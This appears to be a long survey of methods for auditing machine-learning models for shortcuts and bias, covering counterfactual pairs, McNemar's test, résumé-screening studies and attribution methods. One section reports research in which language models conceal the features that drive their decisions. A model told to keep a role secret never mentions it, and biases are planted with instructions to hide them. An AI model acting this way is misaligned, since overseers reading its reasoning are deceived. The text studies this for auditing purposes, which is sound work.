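Delzer and Bender tested how well detection and repair work when data are scarce. They used nine settings drawn from five image collections, four of which had two versions. In the eight artificial settings, an unwanted feature was strongly correlated with the class, and the rarest combinations of feature and class had only eight training images and two validation images each. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal when a model relied on the unwanted feature. On tissue slides where the hospital's colouring matched the presence of cancer in 98% of cases, a model scored 99%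 on the validation images but 55% on a test set with equal numbers of every combination.

Delzer and Bender tried only one detector, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), so their study is more informative about repairs than about detection. For each image, SpRAy makes a heat map of the parts that influenced the model's answer, then groups similar maps. Ideally, the images on which the model used the background end up in one group. This worked consistently only for the bright and dark squares. In four of the nine settings, they got no usable groups. In another, where smiling faces tended to have a bolder watermark, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, and only 20% of them belonged there.

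Automatic grouping almost never succeeded, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on a plot of the heat maps, knowing which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same results. SpRAy also picked up patterns that nobody had planted, such as a black bar across some tissue slides and the background colour in portraits. Delzer and Bender treat these as distractions from the intended feature, but an auditor with no particular feature in mind might consider them the most useful findings, although nobody checked whether the models relied on them.

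The five repair methods intervene at different points:

- Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO gives more weight in training to groups with a high loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the unwanted feature and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the model for responding to it.
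- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine settings. On the squares it raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. It made no difference in one version of the tissue slides, where reweighting, a much simpler method, did best. The other four methods require labels showing which images have the unwanted feature, and they usually did worse with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones. Some groups had only two validation images, so choosing the best settings for a repair depended partly on luck.

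CFKD's lead warrants caution because Bender helped develop the method and because its teacher in these tests was a model trained on balanced data with correct labels. A human expert could be the teacher for photographs of smiles, but a health system with a reliable teacher for medical need would have no reason to train a model on spending.

### UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines a language model's proposals with statistical tests and edits. In the main task, a text classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two widely used classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, in five steps.

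1. GPT-4o, a language model, read 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without the labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a description and as a line of code that returns true or false. One line, for instance, checks whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. After the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.
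3. A program ran every line of code on every example and compared the results with the labels. A pattern had to be associated with a label in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best scores.
4. They then looked at examples where the cue and the label disagree, such as a hypothesis that contains "not" but doesn't contradict the premise. If a classifier answers "contradiction" more often for these than for examples without the cue, it is probably using the cue. All ten patterns passed this check on both classifiers.
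5. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B, without being told the answer, judged whether it was still the same. A pattern counted as verified if its removal significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, and the result was the same in three training runs of each model. Shared words had the largest effect. When an edit left the two sentences with at most two words in common, the probability of "implies" fell by 15 points.

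A correlation in the data does not show that a model relies on it. In Ravuru and Srivastava's results, the odds of a contradiction are 5.39 times as high when the premise contains "there", "is", "was" or "are" and the hypothesis contains "no" or "none". BERT relied on this pattern, but RoBERTa did not. This is a better example than the one they use, the word "never", which they say has an odds ratio of 2.86. Their detailed results give that figure for any negation word in the hypothesis, and both classifiers used that broader pattern.

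The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, pairs a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It failed verification on both classifiers, but this is weak evidence that they don't use it, because the test had only 27 edited examples. The average fall in probability was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that BERT was shown to use. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test this small would miss a real effect of the size they measured about two times in three.

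On two collections of film reviews, the method found patterns such as "terrible" and "superb". Five patterns in one collection and eight in the other had enough examples to test, and in a single training run BERT relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores these words, because each edit had to keep a negative review negative, which left other signs of the opinion in place. When a different technique erased the sentiment patterns from BERT's internal activity, accuracy on one collection fell from 92% to 72%.

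The results for toxic online comments show the difference between relying on a pattern and being wrong to rely on it. Both classifiers relied on all ten patterns that the method found. Six of these included words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and the method found them without identity labels. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the patterns raised its accuracy on the worst-served group from 59% to 72%, about as much as earlier researchers had achieved with hand-labelled groups. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative, so it is hard to call this pattern a shortcut under any of the three definitions. UNMASK's formal definition does not exclude insults, because it covers any feature that changes the probability of a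 label.

The same problem arises with RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, on which Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first three steps. In one subset, answers longer than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected. In the safety subset, refusals of requests involving personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being preferred. Because they had no model to test, these results describe only the answers, and a refusal may have been the desired response.

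GPT-4o could propose patterns without labels, but every later test of those patterns required labels. Finding a pattern again in the other 30% of the data guards against coincidence but not label bias, which affects both parts equally. The edits also require someone to confirm that the correct answer hasn't changed. This is feasible for pairs of sentences. One person reviewed 100 accepted edits, half to sentence pairs and half to online comments, and found that 94 had kept the correct label. But a reader cannot confirm in the same way that two versions of a résumé, one with a gap and one without, describe people who would do the job equally well.

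## Testing reliance by changing the input

An auditor can still find out whether a model relies on the gap by giving it both versions of the résumé and comparing its decisions. This test does not require knowing who would do the job well.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs that an auditor intends to differ in one feature only. Let x⁺ be the version with the feature, x⁻ the version without it, and M(x) the model's decision, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Over many pairs, the effect of the feature is

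Δ = average of M(x⁺) − average of M(x⁻).

This formula includes neither the target nor the label, so the test works without a record of either. However, it cannot show whether the model should rely on the feature. For example, an employer would hope that a relevant qualification has a large effect and a surname has none.

Social scientists used this method on people long before anyone used it on models. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews. An employer might notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so such studies compare averages over many applications. With a language model, an auditor can submit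 each version in a separate session and compare the two decisions about the same application, because the model has no memory of the other version. UNMASK's edits to pairs of sentences worked this way. Researchers can also keep the input fixed and change the model's beliefs, which matters more for models that act as agents.

One changed decision proves little. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may accept an application on one run and reject the identical application on the next. But random changes should go in both directions equally often. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses this fact. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only x⁺, and *c* the number in which it accepts only x⁻. The test ignores all the other pairs and calculates

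(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the feature has no effect, *b* and *c* behave like the counts of heads and tails from a fair coin, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

### The price of not knowing what to look for

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether they include a career gap. In 60 pairs the model accepts only the version without the gap, and in 30 it accepts only the version with it. The gap therefore lowers the acceptance rate by 3 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.0016, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 640 tests.

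That is strong evidence if the auditor suspected career gaps from the start. If the gap was one of many candidates, the evidence is weaker, because an auditor who tests 40 harmless features at the usual 5% level should expect two of them to pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of candidates. The career gap passes with 30 candidates, where the threshold is 0.00167, but fails with 40, where it is 0.00125, even though the model and its decisions are the same.

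Testing more pairs would solve the problem but take more work. The table shows how many pairs an auditor would need if the decisions kept changing at the same rates as in the example.

| Candidates | Threshold for *p* | Pairs per candidate | Decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 385 | 770 |
| 30 | 0.00167 | 990 | 59,000 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 1,040 | 83,000 |
| 80 | 0.000625 | 1,170 | 187,000 |

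Going from one candidate to 80 only triples the number of pairs per candidate, but it multiplies the total number of decisions by more than 240. Most of that increase comes from testing every candidate on the list, and the search still misses any feature that isn't on it.

### An automated search

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated such a search on language models that write out their reasoning before giving a decision. Many developers hope to catch bad decisions by reading this reasoning, so the team looked for *unverbalised biases*, features that change a model's decisions but that the model seldom cites as a reason. The team uses "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

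They tested seven models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, deciding on 2,500 invented loan applications, and deciding on 1,500 invented university applications.

To find candidate proxies, a program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and passes three from each group to o3, an OpenAI model. o3 is prompted to list properties that a biased or dishonest person might use without admitting it. For each property, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to an application and one for removing it. o3 is not given the decisions of the model under test, so it cannot tailor its suggestions to them.

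A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows the instructions and writes both versions of each application. A third, GPT-5.2, then rates up to 100 pairs per candidate on how well they isolate the property. A candidate passes only if at least 75% of its pairs are clean or nearly clean. After this filter and deduplication, 90 candidates remained for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

Next, the model under test judges some unedited applications. If it cites a property as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the program drops that property, because anyone reading the reasoning would notice it. In the hiring task, this left 67 to 82 properties for each model.

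The program next applies McNemar's test with the Bonferroni correction in stages. The first stage uses 200 pairs per candidate, and each later stage doubles the number of new pairs. Repeated testing raises the risk of a false positive, so the early thresholds are much stricter than the final one. If the final threshold is *z* standard deviations, the threshold after a fraction *t* of the data is *z* / √*t*. With 40 candidates, a candidate needs a *p*-value of about 0.000005 to pass halfway through the data, compared with 0.00125 at the end. The program also abandons a candidate when simulations give it less than a 1% chance of passing. Together, these two ways of stopping early reduced the amount of testing by about a third.

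At every stage, another model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of those answers cite the property, the program drops the candidate. The remaining significant effects are the unverbalised biases.

### What the search found

| Task | Favoured applicants | Models | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
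| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Writers of fluent English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Writers with a formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The project cost about $5,000 in fees for using the models and produced 52 findings. Many of these overlap, since o3 proposed six versions of gender for the hiring task alone. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training models not to discriminate, but they have no direct evidence for this.

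The religious effect came from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of its loan decisions, and its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions than for those from the majority religion. Only 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

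In another pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan.

Any single example like this could be due to chance. The published effect of stated ethnicity, 6 points over 1,490 pairs, and its *p*-value together imply about 150 changed decisions, roughly 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 against. If the 30 changes against the applicant are random, about 30 of the 120 in favour probably are too. The overall effect shows that the model relies on stated ethnicity, but a single pair that changed in the minority applicant's favour has perhaps a three-in-four chance of reflecting that reliance.

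The paper's confidence intervals make the evidence look weaker than it is, because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated them with a formula for two separate groups of applicants, which does not account for the pairing. For 17 of the 52 findings, the 95% interval includes zero. In the career-gap example, an interval that uses the pairing runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points, while a formula for separate groups gives −1.4 to 7.4 if the model accepts half of all applicants.

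Repeating the search gives similar but not identical results. Arcuschin and colleagues ran it five times with one model on the loan task and found an effect of gender in all five runs, fluent English in four and minority ethnicity in two. Each effect had the same direction in every run where it appeared.

They also planted biases in 40 cases by instructing a model to approve or reject loans because of a particular feature and to hide this in its reasoning. The search found 34 of them. It missed the other six because the program that checks the reasoning wrongly classified the model as having cited the feature. This test is fairly easy because they told the model *always* to approve or reject on the basis of the feature, which should produce effects far larger than 3 points, and because the planted features came from the search's own list of candidates. It therefore provides little evidence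 about whether the search can detect small effects, and none about features that o3 would never propose.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

The findings exclude some much larger effects that the model cited in its answers. Living near the job raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 20 points in one test, and the model always cited it. Fluent English had an effect of 21.5 points in a hiring test, and the model cited it in 79% of cases. An employer might object to either effect, but could learn of it by reading the model's answers.

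The filter also makes comparisons between models misleading. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, has no unverbalised biases in the admissions task, largely because it often discusses applicants' backgrounds. It cited race or minority status in 67.5% of its answers to unedited university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. For example, it inferred that an applicant called Shanice probably belonged to a minority and counted this in her favour. In the loan task, it often noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. The definition still counts this as citing the background, so a model that is influenced by an applicant's background can escape detection by denying it.

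Deciding whether a model has cited a reason is difficult. The researchers used a program for this, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 84% of 100 examples. Most of its mistakes were marking a reason as cited when the researchers had not, so its errors hide real findings more often than they create false ones.

Reading a model's reasoning is least reliable when the model has an incentive or an instruction to conceal something. Arcuschin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to respond to political statements as a radical Republican. Its rate of agreement rose by 32 points, and it mentioned the role in 48% of its answers. When they also told it to keep the role secret, agreement rose by 39 points and it never mentioned the role. Comparing inputs worked equally well in both cases because it uses only the model's decisions.

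More reasoning training may not make models more likely to mention the features that affect their decisions, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ-32B had extensive reasoning training. On the loan task, both models cited the feature in about 97% of the significant effects, and each had three unverbalised biases left.

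### Testing validity without outcomes

None of these tests shows whether a model chooses good employees. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this without data on job performance by writing pairs of résumés for which the right answer follows from logic.

For a given job *j*, they divide everything a résumé might contain into relevant attributes, X⁺, and irrelevant ones, X⁻. Let f(c) be the attributes of candidate *c*. A valid screener must then obey two axioms:

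- *Strict preference.* If f(c) ∩ X⁺ ⊃ f(c′) ∩ X⁺, the screener must prefer *c* to *c′*. In words, a candidate who has all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more must win.
- *Indifference.* If f(c) ∩ X⁺ = f(c′) ∩ X⁺, the screener must treat the two as equal.

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 advertisements for 25 kinds of job, mostly in technology and sales. For each one, a language model wrote a résumé that met every requirement. It then removed one to three required qualifications to make a worse candidate, or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a better one. To make equally qualified pairs, it reworded a résumé and gave the two versions different signs of race and gender. The screener could choose either candidate or abstain.

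*Criterion validity* is the share of unequal pairs in which the screener chooses the better candidate. *Discriminant validity* is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains. A screener needs both, because one that always abstained would score 100% on discriminant validity but 0% on criterion validity, and one that never abstained would score 0% on discriminant validity however well it chose between unequal candidates.

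The first two columns of results below give a range because two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote separate sets of résumés. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Screener | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Better candidate chosen, three apart | Ties recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
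| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Most mistakes on unequal pairs were abstentions, except those of Llama 3.1 8B, which usually erred by choosing the worse candidate. Llama 3.3 70B recognised nearly every tie, but mainly because it abstained readily, including on about half of the pairs that differed by one qualification. The newer and larger models did better on both measures. Stronger models have since replaced them, so the method may stay useful longer than these scores.

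Some of the recorded mistakes are debatable. In one pair, the extra qualification was a sentence about the candidate's technical curiosity and passion, and six of nine models abstained. A human recruiter might also ignore such a sentence. In another pair, the advertisement required a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". Seven of eight models abstained when comparing a candidate who had a degree with one who listed no education, which is reasonable if the second had equivalent experience.

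When Castleman and colleagues forced a choice between equal candidates, most models chose white men least often, which matches the direction that Arcuschin and colleagues found. GPT-5 showed almost no difference. When models could abstain, the difference depended on how the résumés revealed race and gender. With names alone, models wrongly favoured white men in 10% of the relevant pairs and the other groups in 11% or 12%. With explicit signs, such as an award from a professional association for the candidate's group, the figures were 14% for white men and 22% to 25% for the others. But an association for white men would be unusual, and a screener might hold membership against a candidate for reasons other than his race, so the test with names alone, which found hardly any difference, is cleaner.

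The method's main limitation is that most real candidates are not ordered this way. When one applicant has a better degree and the other has more experience, for example, neither axiom applies. Suppose an advertisement lists ten qualifications, and each applicant has each one with a probability of one half, independently. The chance that one applicant's qualifications include all of the other's is about 11%. With twenty qualifications, it is 0.6%. Real qualifications tend to occur together, which raises these figures, but employers need the most help with the pairs that the axioms don't cover.

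The axioms also assume that the qualifications listed in the job advertisement are the relevant ones. A simple program that counted how many of them each résumé mentioned would score 100% on both measures, whether or not those qualifications made anyone better at the job. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum requirement for a screener, though failing it is good evidence against one. The test may also understate how often screeners fail. When Castleman and colleagues started from real résumés posted on Reddit, the models chose the better candidate 9 points less often on average, again mostly because they abstained more.

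### Edits that change too much

The tests described so far require the two versions to differ in only one feature, but a language model that edits the text may change others too. GPT-4.1-mini often changed a bachelor's degree to a two-year qualification when asked only to replace a prestigious university with a less prestigious college. It also deleted achievements when asked to shorten a résumé. In these cases, a difference in decisions could be a sensible response to a worse résumé.

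The filter that Arcuschin and colleagues used caught both of these examples. It removed 42% of all candidates, including 65% of those for hiring. In a check on 75 pairs, 80% of its ratings were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale. But some faulty edits still passed. In a published example of the effect of formal tone, the applicant asks for money for a nice vacation in the casual version but says in the formal version that the vacation is for him and his family, so a lender might respond to the mention of family and not the tone.

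Filtering also limits what an audit can find. For hiring, one candidate proxy was age, which the editor expressed by adding jobs from twenty years ago or compressing a career into three years. None of the sampled pairs isolated age from experience, so the program dropped age. Its absence from the results is therefore not evidence that the models ignored it.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for faulty edits instead of discarding them. It studies reward models that score a chatbot's answers. A language model edits each text twice, first to reverse the feature and then to restore it, and the two edited versions are compared with each other rather than with the original.

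They tested this on film reviews by adding spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its score. One such review, with 30% of its words misspelled, scored −7.6. The editor rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling without being told to, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this version suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When the editor then restored the vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two edited versions gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole collection, the estimate from double editing stayed near zero however many mistakes they added, while the estimate from single editing became steadily worse.

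The reasoning is short. Suppose a text's score is A(w) + B(e), where *w* is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not, and *e* stands for everything else that editing might alter. Comparing an original that has the feature with a single edit gives

A(1) − A(0) + B(e₀) − B(e₁),

where e₀ describes the original and e₁ the edited text. The last two terms are the error. Comparing the second edit with the first replaces B(e₀) with B(e₂). If the editor's side effects are the same on average in both directions, B(e₂) and B(e₁) cancel over many texts, leaving A(1) − A(0).

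Double editing assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit, and that they add to the score without changing the effect of the feature itself. Correcting spelling satisfies the first assumption, because the editor does it in both directions. Adding a family whenever a letter becomes more formal violates it, as does adding achievements whenever a résumé becomes longer. Double editing would not remove these errors, so auditors still need someone to read the pairs.

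With this correction, Reber and colleagues found that length affected reward models' scores much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Much of the preference for long answers that people often attribute to these models may therefore come from other differences between the answers. Developers had built one of the models to correct several suspected biases in another, including a preference for length, and its improvement on length was smaller by this measure than it had seemed.

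### Features that work in combination

Testing a feature alone may not reveal that a model relies on it. Suppose a career gap lowers a woman's chances of passing a screening model by 6 percentage points and raises a man's by the same amount. If half the applicants are women, the average effect of a gap is zero, and McNemar's test won't detect that the model relies on it.

Changing one feature can also fail to reveal that a model relies on it if another feature carries the same information. A screener might reject anyone whose name *or* address suggests a certain background. For an applicant with both signs, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both would reverse the decision. Mossé and colleagues quote a 2020 decision in which the US Supreme Court described its usual test for discrimination as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". By that test, the screener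 would not be discriminating against applicants with both signs, even though their background is the most obvious.

Auditors can find such combinations by varying several features at once. For *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2025), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues generated 10,800 profiles of freelance programmers from every combination of a set of skills, prices, names and other attributes. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 matches out of 10. On average, a female name changed the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic male name by 0.001, compared with 2.25 points for having too little experience. But the model weighted skills and other signs of competence differently depending on the candidate's apparent gender, ethnicity and education, which an audit that changed only the names and averaged the results would have missed.

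The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features with two values each produce more than a million combinations. Testing only pairs of features requires fewer tests, but 80 candidates still form 3,160 pairs, and the Bonferroni threshold for that many tests is about 0.000016. In practice, auditors have to choose which combinations to test, so they again need to suspect something beforehand.

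### Whether race is a feature that anyone can change

A deeper objection concerns features such as race and sex. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that it is a mistake to detect discrimination by imagining two people who are identical except for race. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) frames the objection in terms of *modularity*, the assumption that one can intervene on one causal path in a diagram and leave the others unchanged. It argues that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to have that sex in a given society. If so, no intervention can change sex while holding those supposed effects fixed.

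Mossé and colleagues illustrate the problem with a résumé that lists Howard University, a historically Black institution. Changing the applicant's race from Black to white while keeping the university gives the same words a different social meaning. The résumé now describes a white person who chose a historically Black university, which is unusual.

A common reply is that a study needs to change only the decision-maker's *perception* of race, which a name can do. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that the same problem then arises in the decision-maker's mind. For example, studies of whether prosecutors treat Black and white suspects differently typically hold criminal record and social class fixed. This could be justified if perceiving someone's race involved no beliefs about their record or class, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann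 consider that implausible. If it does involve such beliefs, the researcher has removed them from the comparison and is no longer measuring the full effect of perceived race. The researcher is also relying on an unstated view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

Mossé and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed but think experiments can still test its effects. They compare race to a colour. When a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Changing whether an object is red also means changing its shade, but red still has effects. Red is a more abstract description of the same colour, and on their view race is likewise a more abstract description of a set of facts about names, ancestry, social ties and so on. An experimenter changes race by changing some of those facts.

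The abstract description is useful only if the details don't matter much. For the bird, changing crimson to cyan must have the same effect as changing scarlet to turquoise. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency and allow it to hold approximately. An auditor can check it for a screening model by signalling race in several ways. Arcuschin and colleagues' editor replaced names, added middle names and sometimes added membership of a historically Black fraternity. In the hiring task, three versions of the race feature had effects of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.4 points on GPT-4.1, and three had effects of 3.5, 3.6 and 5.1 points on QwQ-32B. These effects are reasonably consistent, but the comparison overstates the consistency because the paper gives effect sizes only for versions that passed every check.

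This reply justifies the measurement but not the conclusion people often draw from it. Replacing "Brad" with "Jamal" is a definite edit, and an auditor can report its effect on a model without a theory of race. An auditor who also changed the applicant's neighbourhood, school and clubs would probably get a different number. Mossé and colleagues agree that choosing between such comparisons takes a moral judgement, and offer their framework as a way to make that judgement explicit. Kohler-Hausmann goes further and holds that "discrimination" both describes and condemns an act, so nobody can establish it without a view of what fair treatment requires. An employer who wants to know whether a screener discriminates must therefore decide which differences between applicants the screener may fairly take into account, and cannot settle that by testing more edits.

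## Heat maps, named concepts and the problem of the unknown signal

Editing inputs shows how a model responds to a feature the auditor has already thought of. Other methods examine the trained model more directly to find which parts of an input, concepts or training examples influenced its answer. If these methods worked well enough, an auditor could discover a shortcut without suspecting it first.

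### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to the model's output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. The simplest score is the size of the gradient,

|∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ|,

where F(x) is the model's output for some class and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. It measures how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker.

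The gradient can miss a feature the model relies on heavily. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness of a hospital tag in an X-ray goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At a brightness of 1, the gradient is zero, although deleting the tag would lower the output to 0.

Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the real image x:

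(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

For the tag, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1, and the tag's brightness changes by 1, so the tag gets a score of 1. The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs.

Several sets of plausible axioms lead to this formula and no other, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. The scores also depend on the baseline. If it is black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black mark on an X-ray scores zero however much the model relies on it.

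### Testing a concept

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a model's output, but not what about those parts mattered. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses testing whether the concept "woman" affects a model's score for how much a picture looks like a doctor. No single group of pixels corresponds to that concept.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The auditor chooses a concept after the model is trained and defines it with examples.

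1. The auditor runs images with and without the concept through the model and records the activity of one layer, a list of numbers a(x), for each image.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of lists. Its weights form the concept vector *v*, which points from "without" towards "with".
3. For each image in the class of interest, the auditor calculates the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · *v*, where *h* is the part of the model that turns the layer's activity into a score for the class. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept would raise the score.
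4. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers and *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

| Image | Gradient of the class score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 3 | (−2, 0.5) | −0.8 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of each value, so image 5 counts as much as image 2. A meaningless vector could also score 0.8 by chance, so researchers fit the vector many times and test whether the result is statistically significant. The examples also have to be well chosen, because if all the X-rays with a hospital tag happen to show small hands, *v* may point towards small hands.

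### Ranking training examples

Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training example had counted slightly more in training. For a test image x_t and a training example xᵢ, the formula that Koh and Liang derived in 2017 is

I(x_t, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that extra weight on the example would lower the loss on the test image. An auditor can list the most influential examples for an X-ray with a hospital tag and see whether they have tags too.

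For a network with millions of parameters, H is far too large to calculate directly, and the estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. One workaround is to train a simple linear model to imitate the network and calculate the influences on that model.

### A test with planted signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three approaches on models with flaws they had planted. The models estimated a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised ten breeds of dog. To plant a flaw, the team added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only, such as the hands of children who had not reached puberty.

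They confirmed that a model relied on the signal by using counterfactual pairs. The *spurious score* is

P(model answers class *j* with the signal added | it did not answer *j* without the signal),

where *j* is the class that had the signal in training. They counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

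They then compared the explanations from flawed and clean models using three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a flawed model's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that picks out only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the explanations that flawed and clean models give for ordinary images. A high value is bad, because an auditor who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
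- The false-alarm measure compares the explanations that flawed and clean models give for images containing the signal. A high value is bad, because the clean model appears to use the signal too.

For heat maps, the measures use a standard index of visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and two variants: SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. These are the ranges across the four methods for hand X-rays:

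| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heat maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they often did so for clean models too. For dog photographs, the plain gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal "tag only" map of 0.76 for clean models and 0.71 for flawed ones. An auditor who saw the tag marked would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

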